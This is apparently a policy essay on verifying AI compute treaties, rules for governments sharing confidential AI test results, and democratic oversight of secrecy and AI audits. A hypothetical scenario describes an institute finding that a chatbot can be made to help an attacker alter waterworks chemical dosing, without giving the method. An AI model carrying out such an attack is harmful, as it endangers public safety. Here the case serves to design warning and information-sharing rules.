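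Neither government would trust a monitoring chip made by the other, so MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes using repeated cross-checks and physical monitoring instead. Devices called network taps would record the traffic of the computers doing the AI work. A closed auditing environment would then repeat some of the calculations, compare the results with the records and release only a limited finding. Operators could add the system to existing data centres.

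*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record raw evidence of what a cluster has done, which inspectors could use in later checks. It does not cover how to decide whether the work was allowed or how to find undeclared computers.

A cheat could also exaggerate the work it has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a cheat claiming to have run the same job more times than it did. It could then use the falsely declared chip time for a secret project, and the chips' total use would appear normal.

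Measuring electricity use helps expose covert computing, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power readings alone leave considerable ambiguity. Inspectors can reduce it by repeating the declared work on their own hardware and measuring the energy directly. They need the code and data to do this, so a more accurate check will reveal more secrets unless it takes place in a closed environment like the one MIRI proposes.

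Governments could also commit to a declaration before revealing it. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a digital version of sealed envelopes. A state declares all its sensitive sites at the start and cannot change the list, but reveals it one part at a time as inspections and diplomacy progress. For AI, a country could commit to a full list of its large data centres and reveal the military ones last. Inspectors would still have to visit the sites, because a sealed list can be false. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) also treats cryptography as an addition to inspections.

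### Checking one training run

Suppose country A has promised country B to declare its large training runs, and a company in A plans one that will last 60 days. The two governments could combine these ideas as follows:

1. Before the run, the company commits to a sealed declaration of the code, the data, the number of chips and the total number of calculations.
2. During the run, network taps record what the cluster does. The records stay in A, in a building that both governments guard.
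3. Each week, after the company has sealed that week's records, B's inspectors choose ten segments of the work at random. Computers that both governments have examined repeat those segments inside the building.
4. B learns whether the segments matched the declaration and whether the run is still within the limit. The code and data never leave the building.

If the company had falsified 5% of the segments, the inspectors would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of them in the first week and about an 87% chance within four weeks. B would then have more than a month to respond before the run finished. A single check at the end would be much less useful because, as Daley warns, the company might already have copied the finished model.

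The two governments also need a rule for checks that fail without any cheating, since a faulty chip or a small difference in hardware can change a result. Inspectors should first rerun the failed segment on other machines. If it fails again, B can ask for managed access to the cluster, and A can cover unrelated equipment before the inspectors arrive.

This procedure would not find a data centre that A had never declared. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* sorts ten methods of detecting violations by how much access they need. To find an undeclared site, B would have to start with those that need little or none, such as satellite images. B would also need a good count of A's chips. If A has a million advanced chips and B can account for 98% of them, the missing 20,000 could complete the earlier example's 30-day run in 15 days.

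## Rules for information passed to another government

Inspection records, test results and incident warnings all become harder to protect once they reach another government. The supplier can't choose where the recipient keeps them or dismiss an official who leaks them. It has only the recipient's promise, which needs to settle six things:

- who may read the information
- what they may use it for
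- whether they may pass it on
- how they must store it
- when the restrictions end
- what happens after a leak

It is easy to overlook limits on the purposes for which a government may use shared information, but information can do harm even if it never leaks. In 2002 Canada's federal police gave American agencies information about Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, without their usual conditions on how the agencies could use it, and some of it was wrong. The United States detained Arar in New York and sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian inquiry concluded in 2006 that the Americans had very likely relied on the police information. A file on an AI incident may also contain users' names and what they typed, and a government that receives it to help repair a model should not be free to use it for something else.

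### How originator control works

Intelligence services usually let the supplier of information decide whether the recipient may pass it on. Under this rule, known as originator control or the third-party rule, a British official who receives a Canadian report needs Canada's consent before showing it to France, quoting it in court or publishing it. The same applies to any paragraph the official copies from it into a British report.

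The rule is central to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The partnership grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States on intercepted communications, which barred each side from giving the other's material to a third party without consent. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed, and they did not publish its text until 2010.

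Asking permission to pass on each report would be slow, so suppliers often give some permission in advance. They mark a document with the countries whose officials may read it. They may also add a "tear line", below which they write a less sensitive version for wider use.

Originator control makes services willing to share information because they keep some say over what happens to it. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Green Paper on Justice and Security* (2011), a response from the parliamentarians who oversee Britain's intelligence agencies, warned that if Britain did not respect the confidentiality of the intelligence it received, "we won't get given any". The committee applied this to all foreign intelligence material, "whether sensitive or otherwise". Such a broad rule is useful because the recipient may not know that a dull sentence could identify a source. If the recipient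 decided what was sensitive, the supplier would have to trust it to judge correctly as well as to keep secrets.

### How secrecy spreads

Alasdair Roberts, a scholar of government secrecy, has made the best-known criticism of originator control. In a 2004 article, Roberts called the rule's spread from intelligence services into ordinary government "ORCON creep", after the American abbreviation for originator control. A government that wants information from a more secretive partner has to adopt the partner's rules. Its citizens then can't get the information from their own government, which says it has no right to release it, or from the foreign government, which doesn't answer to them.

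Roberts's main example was NATO. Countries in central and eastern Europe that wanted to join the alliance passed new secrecy laws to meet its security standards, while many of them were also trying to open up their governments after communism. NATO would not publish the standards, so citizens could not check how much of the new secrecy the alliance had required.

Defenders of the rule can reply that without it the supplier would have sent nothing, and citizens would have been no better informed. This argument is good for an intelligence report that depends on a secret source, but much weaker for a test of a commercial AI model, which the recipient could often have run itself. If ten institutes all follow the rule, they can publish a joint report with material from every institute only if the most secretive one agrees.

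### The Binyam Mohamed case

In 2002, Pakistani officials arrested Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, and handed him over to the United States. He said that interrogators in Morocco later tortured him into confessing. By 2008 he was at Guantánamo Bay, facing possible trial by an American military commission. His lawyers believed that the British government had documents that would support his account.

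English courts can order a party that became involved in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, to give the victim information needed for a claim or a defence. Under this power, the High Court ruled in August 2008 that the British government had a duty to disclose the documents to Mohamed's lawyers. At the Foreign Secretary's request, however, the court left seven short paragraphs out of its published judgment. They summarised what American officials had told British officials about their treatment of Mohamed.

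The Foreign Secretary argued that publishing the paragraphs would break the control principle, the British courts' name for originator control. The High Court eventually disagreed, after finding no sensitive intelligence in them. All three appeal judges upheld the decision to publish, according to the summary of the Court of Appeal's *Mohamed, R (on the application)* (2010).

By then an American judge had described the same treatment in a public ruling, and the British government gave this as its reason for accepting the result. It also said, in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Binyam Mohamed torture evidence must be revealed judges rule* (2010), that the judgment upheld the control principle. The judges accepted that the principle was integral to intelligence sharing, but not that it always outweighed open justice.

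The White House was "deeply disappointed" and said it had shared the information "in confidence and with certain expectations", according to Global Issues' *The Seven Paragraphs that Shook US-UK Ties* (2010). But another White House official said there would be no broad review of intelligence cooperation, because both countries needed it more than ever.

Some harm may still have followed. American intelligence officials complained forcefully to the Intelligence and Security Committee, and in 2012 the UK Government said that some allies had taken steps to regulate or restrict their exchanges with Britain. Ministers were asking Parliament for a new law at the time, so they had a reason to stress the damage. Allies most likely became more careful about some material without cutting Britain off.

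Three years after the judgment, Parliament passed the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, which stops courts from using the power Mohamed had relied on to order the disclosure of "sensitive information". This includes anything an intelligence service holds or has supplied, and anything relating to one. A minister can add other information by certifying that its disclosure would damage national security or Britain's international relations, though a party to the case can ask the court to set the certificate aside. The Act also lets courts hear secret evidence in civil cases, with a security-cleared lawyer representing the side that cannot see it.

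The Act defines sensitive information too broadly, because even a harmless document counts as sensitive if the intelligence agencies hold it. The Intelligence and Security Committee had wanted strong protection for foreign intelligence, including either a legal presumption against disclosure or a government veto. But it opposed a blanket ban on disclosing everything the agencies held, and would have protected the agencies' own material only if it was actually sensitive.

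When governments share AI test results, a promise of confidentiality cannot reliably bind a court. The recipient can promise to tell the supplier about a legal demand, ask the judge to protect the details and explain the likely harm from disclosure. It may not be able to keep a promise that no court will ever release the information.

### Five labels for sharing warnings

Cybersecurity teams often have to warn strangers within hours, which leaves no time to negotiate a treaty. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The current version (FIRST, 2022) has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

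| Label | Who may receive the information |
| --- | --- |
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it, such as the people at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | Peers and partner organisations in the recipient's community, but not through public channels |
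| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The source chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows must get the source's explicit permission. This is a form of originator control in which the source gives most of the permission in advance.

TLP:AMBER would suit many AI warnings. It lets recipients share information with clients who need it, and the clients of a team with national responsibilities include the organisations it serves. A national institute could therefore probably pass an amber warning to hospitals that needed it to protect themselves, but not if the warning was marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Adding "STRICT" out of caution may prevent the warning from reaching anyone who can act on it.

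AI safety institutes would need to take more care with TLP:GREEN, because recipients should assume that "community" means people who work in cybersecurity unless the source defines it. The institutes would have to say whether their community includes universities, AI companies or only each other.

The protocol's labels do not specify how to store or encrypt information or when the restriction ends. They carry no penalty for a leak, although the source can stop sharing with whoever was responsible. FIRST says that the labels are not meant to affect freedom of information laws. An institute can mark a test result "TLP:RED" to show how it wants the result handled, but the label may not give the recipient a legal reason to refuse a journalist's request for it.

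### The chemical weapons body's system

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its inspectors see the inside of chemical plants that belong to private companies. Under OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the head of the organisation judges that a leak could do damage. The detailed policy, OPCW (2017), has three levels:

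- *Restricted* is for information whose release would harm the interests of a state, a company or the convention itself. It can include general reports on how well inspections are working.
- *Protected* is for information whose release may cause substantial damage, such as inspection reports and unpublished details of how a plant makes its products.
- *Highly protected* is for information whose release would cause serious damage. Chemical samples, site photographs and detailed customer lists can fall into this group.

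A higher confidentiality level means stronger protection, but not necessarily fewer readers. Every member state receives the other members' declarations, whatever their level, because it needs them to judge whether the others are complying. An AI agreement should also separate protection from access. An official could then mark a declaration "highly protected" to ask the other parties to store it more securely, but not to keep it from them.

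The policy also forbids states from using confidentiality to hide a violation. Inspectors may not record anything sensitive they happen to see that is unrelated to compliance. They can leave plans and photographs locked up at the plant, where they are available for the next inspection but never enter the organisation's files.

The rules on how long information stays restricted are much less suitable for AI. A state can set an end date when it supplies information, but if it doesn't, the restriction lasts indefinitely. The organisation needs the state's written consent to lift the restriction, and then needs separate approval to publish. A chemical process may be valuable for decades, whereas AI developers often replace a model within a year.

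Of the systems considered here, the OPCW has the most complete procedure for handling leaks. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and a state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives access to information about it. The head of the organisation must investigate promptly if a state alleges a breach. Staff who break the rules face discipline, and in serious cases the organisation can lift their immunity from prosecution.

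If a breach of confidentiality involves both a member state and the OPCW, the dispute goes to a special commission, so the state can complain to a body other than the one it blames. The commission started with 20 members, elected by the member states for two years, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997). However, the OPCW is not liable for what its staff leak, so a company that loses a trade secret this way cannot expect compensation from it.

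A leak in 2019 showed the limits of these rules. Internal documents revealed that some staff disagreed with the OPCW's report on a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. An investigation concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had broken their confidentiality obligations, but the argument over Douma continued. An AI body would face the same problem if a tester leaked a result because they thought their managers had buried it.

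### The EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires regulators and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and they must protect it against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

Article 78 does not give the authority that supplied information a general veto over its disclosure. For confidential information about certain systems used by police, border or immigration authorities, an authority must consult the supplier before a disclosure that could endanger security, but it can go ahead despite the supplier's objection. Most usefully for AI safety, the article also preserves authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders.

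The European Commission and EU member states may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if they have a confidentiality arrangement with them that guarantees adequate protection. The founding statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes contains no such arrangement. It is also unclear whether an institute without regulatory powers, such as Britain's, would count as a regulator.

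| | Traffic Light Protocol | OPCW | EU AI Act, Article 78 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may read it | Depends on the label | Staff who need it, and all member states for declarations | People applying the Act |
| For what purpose | Under TLP:AMBER, to prevent harm to the organisation and its clients | To carry out the convention | The task for which the authority obtained it |
| Passing it on | Within the label, or with the source's permission | With the state's consent or under an approved procedure | Warnings allowed, limits on sharing outside the EU |
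| Storage | No rules | Protection matched to the level | Cybersecurity measures, then deletion |
| When restrictions end | No rule | Never, unless the supplier sets a date or agrees later | No fixed date |
| After a leak | No penalty | Investigation, discipline and a disputes commission | Depends on other EU and national law |

None of the three would be enough for AI test results, but each has a useful feature. The Traffic Light Protocol gives advance permission to share information, the OPCW has a procedure for breaches of confidentiality, and the AI Act does not let confidentiality block a warning.

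### The UK–Canada partnership and the Five Eyes

On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says the two governments will hold regular exchanges on the abilities and risks of the most advanced models, explore coordinated evaluations, and share more information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting".

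The announcement does not define what counts as sensitive or specify who will receive the reports. Britain and Canada might keep the reports to themselves and only use the secure systems that the five countries already have, or they might share the reports with all five.

Using these channels makes sense for the most dangerous material. The Five Eyes governments already have secure networks, vetted staff and long experience of respecting each other's restrictions, none of which the Network could build quickly. Their cyber security agencies were also working together on AI before October. In June, they jointly warned business leaders about the growing risk of AI-assisted attacks and called their partnership "deep and transparent".

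But six of the Network's ten members are outside the Five Eyes: the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. New Zealand could receive a Five Eyes report on AI but is not a member of the Network.

The six outsiders could lose access to test results as well as the occasional secret. When British testers send a result to Canada by ordinary means, they can also send it to Japan after checking with the supplier. Once the result is in an intelligence report, releasing it to Japan may require a formal decision by people who did not do the test and have little reason to hurry. Institute staff without the right security clearance may also be unable to read it. The outsiders may respond by sharing less of their own work, including tests in languages that the five countries cannot easily check.

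The public's right to see information can also depend on the channel it came through. If Canada's institute sends a confidential result directly to Britain's, and someone requests it under British freedom of information law, officials normally have to weigh the harm of release against the public interest. If the result came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, it is exempt without any such weighing. The 2013 Act makes a similar distinction in court, because GCHQ is an intelligence service and the AI Security Institute is not. In Canada, officials must generally refuse a request for information received in confidence from a foreign government unless that government agrees to release it or has published it. Roberts's worry about secrecy spreading therefore applies directly to AI testing.

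Britain seems to want partners outside the Five Eyes as well as within it. In May it announced a partnership with Australia's institute that covers testing and research on AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to MLex's *UK, Australia announce AI security partnership* (2026). But in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, named France and Germany alongside Canada as countries Britain would work with. Belonging to the Five Eyes doesn't guarantee access either, as the dispute over American models showed in September.

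Britain and Canada could reduce the harm by writing a tear line for the Network in every sensitive report on AI. It would include the model's name, the seriousness of the danger and the recommended action, but leave out the working prompts and anything from a secret source. The institutes could then discuss the danger with Japan or France without asking permission each time. If a report's writers think even this would reveal too much, they should have to explain why and set a date to reconsider.

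### When the real originator is a company

Originator control is simplest when the supplier owns the information, which an AI safety institute often does not. If the institute's contract with a developer forbids it to share test results outside the institute, the contract overrides a non-binding promise to share them, such as the one in the 2024 memorandum between Britain and the United States.

A developer that stops trusting an institute may not share its next model, and Thurnherr adds that work on shared standards would suffer. Even an institute with legal powers may not know what to ask for if the company stops volunteering information. A company may also object to some recipients more than others, for example if a partner's government supports one of the company's competitors.

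A single report can contain material from several owners, such as a developer's model details, a contractor's test questions, an institute's scores and an intelligence agency's warning. If each of the four has a 90% chance of giving permission within a day, and they decide independently, the chance that all four do so is about 66%. The institute should therefore keep the parts separate and mark who controls each, so that a slow answer from the contractor does not hold up the warning. On the technical side, the computer scientists Peisert, Bishop and Talbot propose principles for systems that record where information came from and give authorised readers, and no one else, immediate access to it.

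As with publication, the developer should control its trade secrets but not the institute's conclusion that its model is dangerous. The contract should name the partner institutes that may receive results, say what each may see before and after release, and allow urgent safety warnings without the developer's consent. If the developer refuses, the institute has to decide whether to accept the model on worse terms. If it does, it should at least tell its partners that it has results it cannot share. Regulators that can obtain information by law, such as the EU's AI Office, do not need to bargain like this, but they still have to protect trade secrets.

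### A model clause

The following clause could go into a memorandum between two institutes. "Supplier" means the institute that sends the information and "recipient" the one that receives it.

1. **Readers.** The recipient shows the information only to staff who need it and to officials on a list that both sides have agreed.
2. **Purpose.** The recipient uses the information only to test AI systems and protect people from them. It does not use it to help a company compete, to attack computers or to investigate individual users.
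3. **Passing it on.** The recipient asks the supplier before sharing the information with anyone else. The supplier answers within five working days. If it refuses, it gives a reason and provides a version that the recipient can share.
4. **Urgent warnings.** If the information reveals a serious danger to life, health or essential services, the recipient may warn anyone who can reduce the danger. It tells the supplier first, gives it up to 24 hours to object if the danger allows, and then makes its own decision. The warning contains only what people need in order to act.
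5. **Independent work.** The recipient may use the information to decide what to test. It may publish the results of its own tests, but not the supplier's confidential questions, prompts or methods.
6. **Courts and legislatures.** The recipient tells the supplier about any legal demand for the information as soon as the law allows, and asks for the details to stay confidential. It obeys its own law. Neither side uses this clause to hide a crime or a broken promise.
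7. **Storage.** The recipient protects the information at least as well as the supplier asked, keeps a record of who has opened it and deletes it when it is no longer needed.
8. **End date.** The restrictions end on the date marked on the information, or after 12 months if there is none. The supplier can extend them by giving a reason in writing.
9. **Leaks.** Whoever discovers a leak tells the other side within 24 hours. The two sides first limit the harm, then investigate, and share what they find. Either may suspend further sharing while it waits for the result.
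10. **Company contracts.** Before sending information, the supplier says which parts a company controls. It does not sign a new contract that would prevent the warnings allowed in point 4.

Most of the clause rightly favours the supplier, because a supplier that fears losing control of its information will send less. The main exception is for urgent warnings, where the recipient makes the final decision because its own people are at risk. A recipient that declared everything urgent would soon stop receiving information, so it has good reason to use this power sparingly.

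### Testing the clause on a model already on sale

Suppose the institute in country A tests a chatbot and finds a way to make it help an attacker change the chemical dosing at a waterworks. The method works in 30 of 100 attempts. A sends the result in confidence to the institute in country B. The chatbot has been on sale in B for three months, and B's waterworks use the same control equipment.

Under strict originator control, B would have to wait for A's permission before acting outside its own institute. If A had used the Traffic Light Protocol, B could probably warn the waterworks under TLP:AMBER but not under TLP:RED. The model clause lets B act regardless of the label.

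On Monday B tells A that it intends to warn the waterworks, and A has until Tuesday morning to object. A asks B not to mention the chatbot, because the developer has not finished repairing it. B agrees, since the waterworks don't need to know about the chatbot. In the warning, B tells them to switch off remote access to the dosing equipment and check its settings by hand. B would not have waited if it had evidence that an attack was under way.

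Meanwhile, B buys access to the chatbot and writes its own prompts. If they succeed in, say, 12 of 50 attempts, B has its own evidence, which it can show to the developer and to a regulator with the power to suspend sales. The developer can examine and answer this evidence, which it couldn't do if B relied on a secret foreign report. B can also tell the public that the model is dangerous without revealing A's result or the prompts.

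If B's prompts fail in all 50 attempts, bad luck is not a plausible explanation, because a method that works 30% of the time would almost never fail 50 times in a row. The developer may have fixed the model, or B's prompts may be worse than A's. B should ask A for a few of the original prompts to find out which. Until B knows, it should leave the warning to the waterworks in place but not publicly accuse the developer.

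A member of B's parliament might then demand to see A's report. B would inform A and follow its own law, perhaps by offering a confidential reading. If a court ordered publication, A might be angry, but it would have known from the start that this was possible.

The clause cannot fully protect A's relationship with the developer. When B's institute complains about waterworks, the developer may guess that A warned it and refuse to give A its next model. A's contract with the developer should therefore have allowed urgent warnings. If it banned all sharing, A could not have sent the result on Monday without breaking the contract. A would first have had to ask the developer for permission, and the developer would have had strong commercial reasons to delay.

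## Who checks what is kept secret

A member of parliament can ask to see a confidential test result if they know it exists. Deep secrets are harder to question because nobody outside the arrangement knows about them.

### Deep and shallow secrets

Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, studies how governments keep deep secrets, whose existence outsiders don't suspect, and shallow ones, whose existence they know about. The distinction comes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who applied it in 1988 to private disputes such as those over contracts. Scheppele thought the law should forbid deep secrets unless there is a compelling reason for them, because people can investigate or walk away only if they suspect that the other side is hiding something.

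Pozen ranks state secrets from shallow to deep by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. At least two rival companies and two government agencies knew about the encryption weaknesses before December 2026. That made the secret shallower than one kept by a single office, because people with different interests are more likely to object. Telling one parliamentary committee also makes a secret shallower, even if the public still knows nothing.

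Pozen finds substantial arguments for keeping some secrets, but thinks hiding their existence is much harder to justify. Hiding a secret's existence does help whoever keeps it, because people don't look for a flaw they have no reason to suspect. Shallow secrets, whose existence is known but whose contents are not, can also conceal illegal conduct, as the law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon points out. People can ask about a secret they know exists, but someone also needs the power to get an answer.

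### Agreeing to secrets nobody has read

Citizens in a democracy are supposed to judge what their government does, yet some policies fail if everyone knows the details. In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political scientist Dennis Thompson (1999) argues that a government may keep something secret if the decision to keep it secret is itself open to public debate. Voters can decide whether the police should use unmarked cars without knowing which cars they are. Similarly, a parliament could publicly approve a rule that its AI institute withholds working attack prompts until the developer has fixed the model.

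Thompson wants a real debate, whereas Immanuel Kant proposed a hypothetical test, which an action passes if an official could announce the principle behind it without defeating its purpose. Because the test applies only to the principle, it may leave room for actual secrecy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. An official can also apply the test alone, without any debate, and will probably pass.

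One objection to Thompson is that voters' consent to secrecy is weak when they don't know what is being kept secret. If they let an institute withhold working prompts, it could also hide an embarrassing result by filing it under "working prompts". Voters haven't agreed to that, and they couldn't tell if it happened.

One reply is that people accept many decisions without knowing everything that went into them. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy*, which revisits Thompson's argument, starts from the idea that political authority is "content-independent", meaning that people have reason to respect a law because of who made it and how, whatever it requires. They might accept an official secret for the same reason, much as the losing side in a trial accepts a verdict without hearing the jury's deliberations.

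But the losing side can help choose the jurors and can appeal. Without similar checks on secrecy, the reply is weak, because voters would be trusting the official who benefits from it. Their consent counts only to the extent that someone checks whoever applies the rule.

### Legislators who may see secrets

Committees with access to secret material are the most common check. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a secret warrantless surveillance programme. The rules did not let him discuss it with his staff or a lawyer. The administration could say it had briefed Congress, but Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not fully evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it.

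A legislator who sees the transcripts of an AI test would be in much the same position. The committee therefore needs at least one technical adviser with a security clearance, and its members need permission to talk to that adviser.

A committee may also be unable to publish what it learns. In October 2019 Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sent the prime minister, Boris Johnson, its report on Russian interference. He did not clear it before the general election that December, and it came out the following July. A fixed deadline for clearance would have prevented much of the suspicion that followed.

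Oversight of AI testing is also split among congressional committees. The science and commerce committees oversee the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while the intelligence committees oversee the NSA. Both agencies heard about the encryption weaknesses, so no single committee is responsible for the whole matter.

Legislators have had trouble getting answers to much simpler questions about the institutes, even when the answers would not have helped an attacker. In December 2023, leaders of both parties on the House science committee complained to NIST that it had published no process for awarding research grants through its new AI institute. In May 2024, the House of Commons science committee said it was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the British institute access to models before release. It asked the next government to name any that had refused.

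The Pentagon's AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, recently cut the list of senior staff on its website to two names. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven, its main AI system for military command. Officials may want to protect staff from foreign spies, but legislators need to know whom to question.

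Congress can also require disclosure by law. *Secrecy and Separated Powers* argues that disclosure rules made through an open process should override a president's claim of executive privilege, the power to withhold information from the other branches. The reason is that people can see and debate a disclosure law before it passes, which they usually can't do with a decision to withhold a document.

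### Judges

Judges can order a government to release information, but they often defer to officials. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. A victim's daughter found a declassified copy in 2000. It described an engine fire and poor maintenance, but not how the secret equipment worked. A later court declined to reopen the case, reasoning that details about the bomber itself could have been sensitive at the time. That court may be right, but a judge could have checked in 1953 by reading the report.

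Deep secrets seldom reach a court. Plaintiffs who challenged American surveillance could not show that the government was watching them, because the surveillance was secret, so the Supreme Court dismissed their case in February 2013.

### The Arar inquiry

Canada's inquiry into the treatment of Maher Arar shows what a well-equipped overseer can do and how originator control can still hinder it. The commissioner, judge Dennis O'Connor, called more than 70 officials as witnesses and collected over 6,500 documents, according to Law Times' *Inquiry into secret actions a challenge*. A senior official later told a parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that O'Connor's team had received complete documents before anyone redacted them for release.

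O'Connor had trouble telling anyone else what he had learned. Most of the important evidence was given in closed hearings, so he planned to publish short summaries of it, partly so that Arar could follow the case. Commission staff removed what they considered sensitive from the first summary. Government lawyers then demanded that whole paragraphs be cut, and O'Connor gave up on the summaries rather than delay the inquiry with a court case. *Arar* (Whitaker 2008) gives this account. Whitaker, who had served on an advisory panel to the inquiry, sides with it.

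The same dispute arose over the final report in 2006. O'Connor had already put the material he considered dangerous in a separate confidential report. The government made 53 further cuts to the public report, and Arar's lawyer Lorne Waldman told The Tyee (2006) that there were "really now three reports".

The cuts came to about 1,500 words, and the two sides took them to court. Federal Court's *Canada v. Canada (Comm. of Inquiry—Arar)* (2007) sets out the test the judge, Simon Noël, applied to each passage:

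1. The passage has to be relevant.
2. The government has to show that releasing it would probably harm international relations, defence or security. A mere possibility is not enough.
3. If it would, the judge weighs that harm against the public interest in disclosure.

Noël called the third-party rule essential to modern police and intelligence work, but treated a breach of it as one harm to weigh against others. He read the full report, including the confidential volumes, and questioned witnesses in private.

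His secret reasons were released two years later, with many parts blacked out, as the Federal Court's *Public Reasons for Order* (2009). They show how far officials had stretched the third-party rule. Canadian police had obtained warrants using a "confession" from Syria by another Canadian, Ahmad El-Maati, without telling the court about Syria's human rights record. El-Maati said he had confessed under torture. The government claimed that the third-party rule protected the passage describing this, but the head of Syrian military intelligence had given the police the confession without asking them to keep it secret.

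Noël accepted a few of the government's claims and ordered the release of much of the rest, almost a year after the report appeared. Some of the cuts were mentions of the CIA and FBI, which any informed reader could have guessed. Another passage showed that Canada's security service knew the Americans were likely to send Arar to Syria. Whitaker concludes that the release embarrassed the government but did no harm to national security.

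In the Arar case, officials used originator control to limit what an overseer could publish, while the German government used it to limit what overseers could read. A parliamentary inquiry asked for the list of search terms that the NSA had given to German intelligence. The government refused because the United States had not consented, and let one former judge read the list instead. The Constitutional Court accepted this in 2016, but in 2020 it ruled in another case that the law must not let the third-party rule obstruct oversight of foreign surveillance.

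An AI agreement can avoid the problem by stating in one sentence that each government's official reviewers count as part of the recipient, not as a third party. The reviewers would still have to protect what they read.

### Experts with security clearances

Judges and legislators may not understand a technical secret, so governments sometimes invite specialists to examine it. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the NSA's mass collection of phone records and reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Outsiders could not have established that, and the board published it without revealing any sources. But in January 2025 President Trump dismissed three members, leaving the board without a quorum.

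Experts can also miss a problem when officials ask them to examine only part of a system. In 1993 the US government let five outside cryptographers study the secret algorithm in its Clipper chip, which scrambled phone calls but gave the police a way to listen. They reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking the algorithm. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could defeat the part of the system that gave the police access. This flaw could exist even if the experts were right about the algorithm.

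A panel on AI tests should therefore choose its own questions and say publicly what it did not examine. Members also need fixed terms, so that an official who dislikes a finding can't remove them.

### The auditors that AI companies have promised

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each developer for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as follows:

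- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

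In December Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by that date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A board committee could therefore hold its first meeting on time but before any audit is complete.

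The accord does not define who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts, and Congress then restricted the other services auditors may sell to companies they audit.

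Even a strict auditor may struggle to do the job. Illinois has passed a law that requires audits of AI developers, but a column republished by Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argues that the profession it describes does not exist yet. AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

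The accord's larger weakness is that it relies on part of the company's own board to receive the audit results and act on them. Diakopoulos (2026) explains in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits only produce information, and someone else has to act on it. The board members may well be conscientious, but voters and foreign governments can't tell. Each company should at least publish the auditor's name, the auditor's other business with the company, what the auditor examined and whether it found the controls adequate, none of which would reveal a trade secret.

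Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the White House task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability". The task force has until mid-February 2027, 120 days after its meeting on 15 October, to complete its work. That would be a good time to settle who may audit and who sees the audit report.

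### Freedom of information requests

Anyone can ask a government agency for records under freedom of information law, but the exemptions cover most of what an AI safety institute would want to withhold.

| Reason for withholding | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National security | Exempt if officials have properly classified it | Exempt if security requires it, after weighing the public interest. Anything supplied by an intelligence agency is exempt without weighing |
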